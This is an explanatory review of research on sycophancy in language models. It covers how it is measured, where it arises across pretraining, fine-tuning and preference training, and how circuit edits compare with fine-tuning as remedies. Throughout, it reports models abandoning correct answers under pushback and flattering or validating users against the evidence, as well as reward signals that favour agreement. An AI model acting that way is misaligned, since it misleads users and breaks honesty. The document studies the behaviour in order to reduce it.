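In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic models with short user biographies. In one, a researcher named Alice says she disagrees with the claim that most recent work in her field is on the wrong track, then asks whether the assistant agrees with that claim. Larger models repeated the user's view more often. Large base models did this too, and reinforcement learning from human feedback hardly affected it. Perez and colleagues found this unsurprising because sites such as Reddit contain many conversations between people with similar views.

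OpenAI's base models behaved differently. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on them. A model that ignored the user's view would side with the user 50% of the time. The base model davinci did so 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%. A commenter got 56.7% from the base version of GPT-4. Two models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions were much more sycophantic. Counting the answers as Perez's team had done made little difference. nostalgebraist also asked how a base model could know that an unfamiliar "Assistant" agreed so strongly with the user, since a well-calibrated predictor should be unsure. The two companies' training text may have differed, but nobody has explained the gap.

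In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five finished assistants, found all of them sycophantic, and attributed this partly to human preferences. When a user objected to correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To find out whether people reward such behavior, the team analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labeled each pair for 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted the preferred answer from the labels. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. The team also found sycophancy at the start of reinforcement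 learning and concluded that earlier training probably contributes.

### Gap, push and flip

Some of this disagreement comes from counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if a suggestion outweighs how firmly it held the original one, so a low count can mean either that the suggestion had little influence or that the model was very sure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure the two separately. They give a model a multiple-choice question alone, then again after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read off the probability of each letter. If $a$ is the model's own answer and $x$ is the suggested one, then

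$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{gap}_s = \log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s ,$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the suggestion and $p_s$ the probability with it. The first gap is the lead that the model's own answer has over $x$, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion takes away. A flip means that $x$ becomes the most probable answer, which requires a push at least as large as $\text{gap}_0$.

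Suppose, as an invented example, that a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and a wrong answer, B, 20%. The correct answer's lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities, is log 3, or 1.10. After the user suggests B, the correct answer has 35% and B has 50%, so the lead falls by 1.46 to −0.36 and the model switches to B. Now suppose that post-training makes the model more confident, with 96% on the correct answer and 2% on B, a lead of 3.87. If the user's suggestion again lowers the lead by 1.46, the lead is still 2.41, and the correct answer is 11 times as probable as B. Someone counting switched answers would conclude that post-training had eliminated the model's sycophancy, although the suggestion has as much influence as before.

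Something like this happened in the real models. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, from base models through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization to the released versions. Depending on the lineage and the questions, post-training multiplied the top answer's typical lead over the second choice by about 2 to 20, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. Released models often switched answers less than their base models did, even though they were pushed at least as much.

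### Suggestions in the prompt

Yao and colleagues tested whether models weigh a suggestion by its source. They varied who made the suggestion, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it. They used four sets of questions and looked mainly at wrong suggestions on questions the model got right by itself.

All the base models already ranked these suggestions, and in much the same order as their descendants. For example, a professor's statement pushed them more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The team relied on ten such comparisons. Across the lineages and question sets, the released model agreed with its base model about which suggestion was stronger in 196 of 200 cases. (Two lineages start from the same Llama base model, so the sample contains only four distinct base models.)

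The effect in base models is modest, and much of it comes from the mere mention of an answer rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" recommends nothing, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. Compared with this bare mention, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7. A suggestion from an unreliable stranger had about the same effect as the bare mention, so base models did little to discount a bad source.

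Post-training mainly changed how far apart the suggestions scored. In three lineages, suggestions from the professor and the user scored two to four units higher than a bare mention in the released models, while models descended from the Llama base changed little. This fits the earlier finding that most of the attention heads behind sycophantic agreement already exist in base models.

### Objections after an answer

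The results were very different in conversation. After a model answered, Yao and colleagues replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. They sorted the questions into fifths by how firmly the model had held its answer, to compare models at equal certainty.

When each model's correct answers were sorted into fifths by how firmly it held them, base models gave up 20% or less of the answers in most fifths and almost none in the firmest. Released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. The chat template doesn't explain the difference, because the base models used it too.

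Sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimization. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave way to the user most often, and preference optimization reduced the rate, but in OLMo-2 the rate rose at every stage.

When the user's reply was instead "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to B on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo-2 switched on all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was updating on evidence would change a firm answer less readily than a less firm one. Qwen2.5 Instruct behaved that way, switching on about a quarter of its firmest answers, so post-training doesn't have to produce indiscriminate compliance.

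The evidence on bare objections comes from only three base models, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The base models also yielded more often on one set of two-option questions. Yao and colleagues cite another study in which base models with three to four billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge. When base models do keep their answers, they may be copying them from earlier in the text, since pretraining strongly rewards copying. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from giving the objection little weight.

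### Scores before and after preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* used three existing tests to track sycophancy through three openly documented training pipelines. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a math or medical question when someone argues for a wrong one. The Perez test is the one with biographies. ELEPHANT measures whether a model responds to requests for personal advice and other open-ended prompts by validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting the user's framing. The table gives scores in percent, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

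| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
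| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. These results are good evidence that preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in these models.

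The 92% somewhat understates the effect of preference training, though, because a model with no tendency to agree would score 50% on the Perez test, not zero. Measured from that baseline, Tülu 3 had 34.8 points of sycophancy after fine-tuning and 42.0 after preference training, so the earlier stage accounts for 83% of the total. The biggest late increase on that test came after preference training, when a final stage of reinforcement learning added 11.7 points to OLMo 3's score.

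The ELEPHANT results show the clearest jump at supervised fine-tuning. On one set of advice questions, OLMo 3 validated the user's feelings in 47% of its coherent answers as a base model and 84% after fine-tuning, while people did so in 19% of theirs. Comforting someone doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with them against the evidence, so the increase is partly a change in tone. The base models' scores are also uncertain because the team discarded more than half of those models' answers as incoherent or unresponsive.

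The researchers looked for a cause in the training data by finding a direction in each model's internal vectors that separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, then scoring training examples along it. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But one typical high-scoring example was a math problem about Mr. Johnson taking his children to the pool. The direction may partly reflect cheerful wording or named people, so these scores are weak evidence about which data causes sycophancy.

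The team also notes that its experiments can't rule out an indirect effect of human preferences. Much of the fine-tuning data came from other companies' models, which had already been through preference training, so those preferences may have shaped the fine-tuned models through the answers they learned to imitate.

### Why the base models' scores conflict

On SycEval, the base models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, and fine-tuning lowered the rate. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers and that fine-tuning caused the models to abandon them. The tests differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

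Every challenge in the SycEval experiment named a wrong answer, and some also added a claim of expertise, an invented argument or a made-up citation with an abstract. Half of the challenges came before the question rather than after the model's answer. The 59% to 78% range therefore includes both giving way in conversation and following a suggestion in the prompt. Yao's team found that base models also follow such suggestions.

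The layout of the follow-up probably mattered too. The prompt gave base models their first answer, the user's challenge and then the words "Revised Answer:". In ordinary text, a different answer usually follows those words, so a base model that changes its answer there may just be predicting the document correctly.

The two studies also score answers differently. Yao's team reads the probabilities of a few letters, which gives a clean measurement but leaves out arguments and longer replies. In the SycEval experiment, models wrote full answers and another model judged them. Any change from a correct answer to an incorrect one counted as sycophancy, even if the new answer wasn't the one the user had suggested. A weak base model can get a math problem right one time and wrong the next without any pressure, and the experiment had no neutral follow-up to show how often that happens.

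Both studies tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and their results nearly agree where their tests are most alike. The model gave way in 59% of the SycEval challenges. In Yao's experiment, it switched answers on about half of the questions when the user's reply named another answer. Both studies also found that preference optimization made Tülu 3 give way less often, while OLMo models gave way more often after fine-tuning, though the studies tested different versions of OLMo.

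So a base model's behavior depends heavily on whether the user names an alternative. The SycEval results show that base models readily abandon a correct answer when the prompt supplies a wrong one and invites a revision, but not that they give in to disagreement alone. Yao's experiment is better evidence on that question, and it suggests that giving in to disagreement alone comes from post-training.

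### How preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically why preference training sometimes increases sycophancy and sometimes reduces it. In the method they analyze, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to get high rewards $r$ without moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

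$$P_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{P_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{k r(y)}}{Z},$$

where $k$ is how hard training pushes toward high rewards and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{kr}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over the rest. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

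$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0} .$$

If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correction, training raises agreement to 40% with $k = 1$ and to 65% with $k = 2$. If corrections earn one point more instead, agreement falls to 8% with $k = 1$. If $p$ is zero, it stays at zero. In this idealized account, preference training can therefore greatly strengthen a tendency that arose earlier, but it can't create one.

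When $k$ is large, sycophancy may increase even if corrections earn higher rewards on average, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate $m_1$.

To measure how often rewards favor agreement, the team took questions on which the user had a mistaken view and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The team then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

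This helps explain the uneven effects of preference training in other studies. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two forms decreased when they used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. In a separate test, the preference model chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a detailed correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, and less often on easier ones.

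Newer evidence suggests that raters' general preference for agreement is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored how strongly each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values.

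Preferring agreement is reasonable when the user is right, and the preference was often strongest in those cases. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How developers collect preferences, and from whom, seems to matter a lot. A reward model could also learn to reward agreement in general from the many cases where agreement is right.

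Developers can introduce the same bias without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with another model as the judge, and compared grading instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony with instructions that played those values down. Emphasizing them led to inappropriate agreement about three percentage points more often. The effect is small, especially since the team chose values they expected to produce it.

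The reward can matter much more, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI said it had overtrained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other reward signals that had kept sycophancy in check.

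### Why deference might lower pretraining loss

Deferring to a suggestion lowers pretraining loss only if the text after a claim tends to agree with it. Nobody appears to have measured how much worse a model would predict its training text if it didn't defer. There are at least three plausible reasons it would do worse, and researchers have tested them only indirectly.

One explanation is that claims are evidence. If a passage reports that a professor chose B, the answer later in the passage is more likely to be B, and a good predictor should take account of that. The ranking of sources in base models supports this explanation, as does a comparison of model sizes by Yao and colleagues, in which larger base models gave the professor more weight relative to the user. However, base models that weighed evidence well should also have discounted the stranger who is almost always wrong, and they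 didn't.

Copying may also contribute, since a model that tends to repeat earlier words will favor B after any mention of it. The large effect of merely mentioning B fits this explanation. If copying is responsible, that part of the shift toward B is a by-product of a tendency that Şahin and colleagues showed to be very useful for prediction, and it has little to do with respect for the speaker.

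The third explanation, from Perez and colleagues, is that people online often talk to others who share their views. OpenAI's base models scored near neutral, which is evidence against a strong general effect. But people often agree on some forums and argue on others, so a base model could learn to do either depending on the setting. To test this, researchers could count how often replies agree in different parts of the training text, then check whether the base model agrees more when a prompt resembles the parts with more agreement.

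Researchers could try to separate copying from the weighing of evidence by giving the same suggestions to Şahin and colleagues' two models. If the model trained without a reward for copying responded much less to a bare mention of B but still gave extra weight to a professor's suggestion, the two effects would have different sources. If it also stopped giving the professor extra weight, copying would explain more of what looks like deference.

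## Do circuit-level edits remove sycophancy better than fine-tuning?

Researchers can reduce sycophancy by editing or retraining a small set of attention heads. Training only those heads works at least as well as training every weight and does less damage to other skills, but LoRA fine-tuning comes close. There is less evidence about switching the heads off. Several of these methods also make a model more likely to ignore users who are right.

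### The heads behind a suggestion

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin studied how models answer multiple-choice questions when added text, called a cue, points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. The cue was a user's suggestion ("I think the answer is B"), an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or a worked example that gives the same question a wrong answer. A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option with it.

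To find the heads responsible, they used activation patching. They ran the model without the cue and saved each head's output at the last position, where the answer begins. Then they ran it with the cue, replaced one head's output with the saved version, and checked whether the right answer came back. Patching the second head in a layer changes the sum of the heads' outputs to

$$h_1^{\text{cue}} + h_2^{\text{no cue}} + h_3^{\text{cue}} + \dots + h_n^{\text{cue}} .$$

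Unlike ablation, patching puts in what the head would have written if nobody had suggested an answer.

The researchers ranked heads by how many answers each one restored, then patched the top eight together, mostly on new examples. This restored 92% of the lost answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Patching random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. The four kinds of cue also act largely through the same heads. When the researchers chose heads using three kinds of cue, patching them restored 60% to 98% of the answers lost to the fourth kind in the two models they tested. The effect was more spread out in the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, where patching eight heads restored only 44%.

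Patching can help find a mechanism, but it can't easily serve as a repair because it needs a copy of the prompt without the cue. Ablation doesn't need one, but in four of five models, ablating the best head that Gupta, Zhang and Jin found lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head. In OLMo-2-7B, ablating the best head lowered caving from 58% to 48%, but accuracy without a cue also fell from 100% to 83%. They did not report ablating all eight heads together.

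*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports better results from ablating several heads at once. The researchers first separated heads that carry the user's opinion from heads that fetch the answer. They did this by comparing prompts that included an opinion with prompts that had none but swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads in the later layers mattered in both cases, so they probably fetch whatever answer the model is going to give. A group of earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Ablating a few of these opinion heads removed most of the sycophancy on science questions, and the model stayed almost as accurate on prompts without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads carried the opinion. All the opinions in this test were wrong, so the test doesn't show whether the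 edited model would still take a correct hint.

The circuit that Gupta, Zhang and Jin found matters much less outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions, patching it restored 16% of the answers that Gemma-2-2b had lost when a user stated a belief, compared with 1% to 7% for random heads. In Llama it restored 7%, barely more than the best random set. The opinion heads may generalize better, since eight of the ten most important were the same on trivia as on multiple choice. But this overlap doesn't show how much of the behavior those heads account for, which could still be small.

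### How old heads start working in chat

Base models already lean toward suggested answers, so these heads may come from pretraining. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested this in Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning, by replacing two sets of weights in six of the heads with the base model's: those that help determine where a head attends and those that shape its output. If fine-tuning had taught these heads to follow cues, this should have made the model choose the suggested option less often. But it chose that option on 81% to 82% of the cued prompts, compared with 80% before. Copying the first 12 layers of the tuned model into the base model raised the base model's rate from 21% to 90%, so copied weights can change this behavior.

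A copied head still receives its input from the tuned model's other layers. The experiment therefore shows that the difference in caving isn't in the copied heads' weights, but post-training could have changed their input.

The prompt format can make it look as if post-training created sycophancy. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin used the chat template, the Llama base model caved on none of the 40 questions that both it and the tuned model could answer, while the tuned model caved on 48%. In plain text, where the base model can answer many more questions, the base model caved on 75% and the tuned model on 58%. With plain-text prompts, tuning significantly lowered the rate of caving in four of six models.

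Very little training is enough to make a base model cave in chat. The team fine-tuned the Llama base model with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. On a set of cued prompts, it then picked the suggested option 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads undid 54% to 73% of the new caving. Training on 200 examples of code had a similar but slightly smaller effect. Without a cue, the lightly tuned models answered fewer questions correctly than the fully tuned model.

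Two changes that involved no training also made the base model pick the suggested option more often. Putting eight ordinary exchanges in chat format before the question raised the rate from 22% to 69%. The researchers also added the average difference between the tuned and base models' internal vectors at one early layer to the base model. It then picked the suggested option 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the tuned model and 18% for the base model with a random direction added. They did not report subtracting this difference from the tuned model, which would have tested whether doing so removes sycophancy.

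Given these results, developers probably could not prevent this kind of sycophancy just by deleting sycophantic examples from their fine-tuning data, because learning to answer in chat format seems to bring it out as a side effect.

Reinforcement learning then makes it somewhat stronger. Let $S$ be the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the option it points to. In 12 of 13 comparisons, $S$ was higher after the final reinforcement learning stage than after preference optimization, typically by a few percentage points. To find out why, Gupta, Zhang and Jin ran each checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other one produced on the same prompt, in six middle layers. They measured the share of the difference that moved with the patterns:

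$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}} - S_{\text{own}}} .$$

For suggested answers, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in Tülu 3 and OLMo-2, in both directions. Giving the final model its predecessor's attention patterns therefore undid most of what reinforcement learning had added, and answers to questions without a cue stayed correct. The edit is precise, but it requires running both models and doesn't remove the much larger effect that predates reinforcement learning.

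In the Tülu 3 controls, two random sets of layers moved about as much of the difference as the six middle layers did, which failed a criterion the researchers had set in advance. Both sets included the layer with the main attention head that restores answers when patched. In a second round that excluded this layer, none of 40 random sets moved as much as 30% of the difference. The researchers list 13 such criteria that their results failed to meet, so the details of the reinforcement learning account need replication.

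### Training only the parts that matter

Another approach uses the circuit to decide which weights to train. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) call this pinpoint tuning in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*. They studied how chat models respond when a user challenges their answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" To find the attention heads involved, they replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt where the user instead says "I do think that is true", and measured how far the model shifted from apologizing toward standing by its answer. About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect.

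They then trained only the top heads on conversations built from exam, math and trivia questions. In these conversations, the model keeps a correct answer when challenged and revises a wrong one. For comparison, they trained all the weights on the same data. The table gives results in percent.

| Model | Weights trained | Correct answers kept after a challenge | Grade-school math | Writing code |
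| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 19 | 34 | 23 |
| Llama-2-13B | All | 84 | 25 | 18 |
| Llama-2-13B | 64 heads | 87 | 35 | 21 |
| Llama-2-70B | None | 24 | 50 | 38 |
| Llama-2-70B | All | 86 | 45 | 9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 192 heads | 91 | 51 | 37 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 64 | 43 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | All | 78 | 32 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 heads | 85 | 44 | 36 |

Pinpoint tuning changed 168 million of Llama-2-13B's 13 billion weights. It reduced sycophancy slightly more than full fine-tuning did and mostly avoided the loss of other skills.

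The full fine-tuning may have been a weak baseline, though. Mistral's accuracy on a reasoning test fell from 66% to 8%, which suggests that training broke something basic, such as the format of its answers. LoRA is a fairer comparison because it also limits how much the model can change. The LoRA-tuned Llama-2-13B kept 80% of its correct answers when challenged and scored 38% on grade-school math, so LoRA preserved math ability without the need to locate a circuit.

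Choosing the right heads helped, but most of the improvement didn't depend on finding the circuit. When Chen and colleagues trained 64 random heads in Llama-2-13B, the share of correct answers the model kept rose from 19% to an average of 74%, 13 points lower than with the chosen heads. Combining LoRA with the chosen heads kept 86% of correct answers, about the same as pinpoint tuning, and made the model less likely to apologize for them.

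Chen and colleagues also ablated the heads, which comes closest to a direct comparison of circuit edits with fine-tuning. As they replaced more heads with their average outputs, Llama-2-13B's apology rate fell from 100% to 18%. The model still wrongly apologized 38% of the time after full fine-tuning and 28% after pinpoint tuning, although these figures may not cover the same questions. Ablation improved accuracy after a challenge less than pinpoint tuning did, raising it from 30% to somewhere between 40% and 44%, compared with 48%. An ablated model can evidently stop apologizing and still change its answer. The math and coding tests did not include the ablated model, so ablation's effect on other skills is unknown.

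In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained selected neurons instead of heads. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a probe on these features to detect sycophantic answers, then traced the probe's weights back to about 3% of the neurons in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They then trained only those neurons on prompts that contained a false belief, paired with answers that did not go along with it.

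The next table shows how often the models agreed with the user on Perez and colleagues' biography tests, where 50% is neutral. The synthetic data consisted of examples where the user's opinion doesn't affect the right answer.

| Model | Training | Language research | Politics | Philosophy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 91% | 50% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Synthetic data | 49% | 49% | 80% |
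| Gemma-2-2B | Pinpoint tuning | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Selected neurons | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Synthetic data | 99% | 75% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Pinpoint tuning | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Selected neurons | 83% | 86% | 61% |

Tuning the neurons greatly reduced agreement on two of the three subjects but increased it on politics, by 29 points in the smaller model. On average, it did no better than synthetic data on Gemma-2-2B but clearly better on Gemma-2-9B. A model whose answers no longer depended on the question would also score about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues did not test general ability, but they warn that training so few neurons can easily go too far and make a model forget other things.

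Their results don't show that the autoencoder found the right neurons either. A simpler probe, trained on the model's raw activity, weighted the neurons very differently. Training the neurons the probe picked worked nearly as well on the smaller model and had mixed results on the larger one. They did not try training randomly chosen neurons.

A comparison from August 2026 is less favorable to pinpoint tuning. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports a test of how often SmolLM3-3B changed its answer when a user's opinion came before the question. The model was trained on 800 true-or-false questions and tested on 100 others. The paper's own method uses reinforcement learning without an answer key. It samples 64 answers to each question, each with a prediction of how common the answer "true" will be, and rewards answers that are more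 common than predicted.

Every model was tested with a plain prompt and with one that also asked for a prediction. Training used the plain prompt for pinpoint tuning and synthetic data, and the prediction prompt for the new method.

| Method | Answers changed, plain prompt | Answers changed, prediction prompt | Accuracy change without an opinion, prediction prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinpoint tuning of 32 heads | 3% | 19% | −15 points |
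| Synthetic data | 1% | 2% | +6 points |
| Reinforcement learning without labels | 4% | 7% | 0 points |

Before training, the model changed about 23% of its answers with the plain prompt and 26% with the other prompt. Pinpoint tuning worked well with the prompt used in training, but most of the benefit disappeared when the prompt changed, and the model became less accurate. Synthetic data did better on both prompts with the same amount of computing. The new method used about 80 times as much computing, so it makes sense mainly where correct answers are scarce.

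Mytsyk and colleagues applied every method through LoRA and trained each model once, so their experiment tests their version of pinpoint tuning and is not an exact replication. Still, it suggests a weakness in training so few heads. The chosen heads may learn a response to one kind of prompt, whereas a change spread over more of the model has a better chance of carrying over to other kinds.

### Losing useful deference

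A model should change its answer when a user gives it a good reason, or when the user is likely to know better. Gupta, Zhang and Jin showed how easily an edit can remove this along with sycophancy. They multiplied the model's attention to the cue by a factor $\lambda$. If a head gives token $j$ the weight $a_j$, its new weight is

$$a_j' = \frac{\lambda_j a_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k a_k},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is $\lambda$ for tokens in the cue and 1 for all others. The division makes the weights sum to one again.

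Gemma-2-2b picked a wrong option 84% of the time when the user suggested it and 14% of the time without a suggestion. Cutting attention to the suggestion to a tenth lowered the 84% to 31%, removing about 75% of the effect. But when the user suggested the correct option, the same edit lowered accuracy from 98% to 67%. Accuracy was 57% with attention to the suggestion switched off entirely, so the edit removed 76% of the benefit of a correct suggestion. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, the edit removed 85% of the harm from wrong suggestions and 60% of the benefit from correct ones.

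The edit doesn't distinguish good suggestions from bad ones, and Gemma itself distinguishes them poorly. Gemma picked the suggested option 71% of the time even when the user began, "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong." If the model treats all suggestions much alike, weakening the mechanism will reduce the influence of all of them, including the good ones.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds the same link across many models. For half of the questions, which the model had answered wrongly, the user asserted the correct answer. Models that adopted more wrong assertions also adopted more correct ones, with a correlation of 0.90 among open models. The comparison included models instructed not to be sycophantic and open models whose internal vectors the researchers had steered, so both remedies seem to make models less likely to adopt users'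 assertions in general, whether wrong or correct.

Fine-tuning can have the same drawback. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured two behaviors separately in four open models. One was giving up a correct answer when the user named a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" The other was correcting a wrong answer after seeing a reference note with the relevant evidence. They then used DPO to train the models to keep correct answers under pressure.

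On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure made it give in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes 54 points less often when shown the evidence. On questions about obscure people and works, however, the same model gave in 42 points less often and became better at using evidence. Three of the four models gave in less often after training in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those combinations at least one measure of using evidence got worse, sometimes by only a point or two. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, rarely gave in before training, and training made it give in more often.

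Results were better when the training data also included examples in which the model should accept evidence, but the two behaviors still failed to improve together in seven of 16 combinations.

To look for an explanation inside the models, Ma and colleagues ranked neurons and attention heads by how much they contributed to giving in to pressure and to using evidence. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for giving in were also in the top 50 for using evidence, as were 26 to 35 of the top 50 heads. This overlap may overstate how much the two behaviors share. Both rankings measured effects on the choice between a right and a wrong answer, so any part that writes out the final answer would rank highly in both. The prompts with swapped letters in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* deal with this problem, but nobody seems to have used them to compare pressure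 with evidence.

The average changes that pressure and evidence made to the models' internal vectors also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.6. If $v_p$ is the direction for pressure and $v_e$ the direction for evidence, researchers can remove the part they share:

$$v_p^{\perp} = v_p - \frac{v_p \cdot v_e}{\lVert v_e \rVert^2}\, v_e .$$

Ma and colleagues steered the models with directions corrected in this way. Ten of 36 settings improved the use of evidence without making the model give in more, up from five with the uncorrected directions. In the best corrected setting for Llama-3.1-8B, the model gave in 9 percentage points less often and used evidence slightly better. This gain is small, and it is probably overstated because it comes from the best of many settings on one dataset.

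Having the model reason before it answers is a less intrusive remedy, at least for questions it can work out. In Gupta, Zhang and Jin's tests, this lowered Tülu 3's caving rate from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Steering models toward higher confidence was unreliable, lowering caving in seven of the 13 combinations of model and layer tested and raising it in the other six.

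### Suggestions and objections

Leaning toward an answer in the prompt and backing down after an objection have partly different origins, and they seem to rely on partly different heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that eight of the ten most important early heads were the same whether the prompt suggested an answer or the user objected and named another one. When the user only expressed doubt, the overlap with the suggestion case fell to four. Several of the other heads carried information about the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Ablating the opinion heads should therefore do less to stop a model from backing down after a bare objection, but the study's main ablation test covers only suggestions.

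Patching gives some direct evidence of a difference. In conversations where the user challenged a correct answer, Gupta, Zhang and Jin patched a few of the attention heads they had identified. This restored 75% of the abandoned answers in Gemma-2-2b, close to the 80% restored by patching a slightly larger set after suggestions. In Llama-3.1-8B it restored only 44%, compared with 92% from patching eight heads after cues in the prompt. Blocking attention in just six layers to the challenge and the scripted reply after it stopped almost all backing down in both models. But this mostly hides the challenge from the model, so it would presumably hide a justified challenge too.

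*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also finds that a few heads, mainly in the middle layers of Gemma-3, carry most of the sycophancy signal. It proposes steering these heads, which might reduce sycophantic responses to objections more than editing heads chosen for their response to suggestions.

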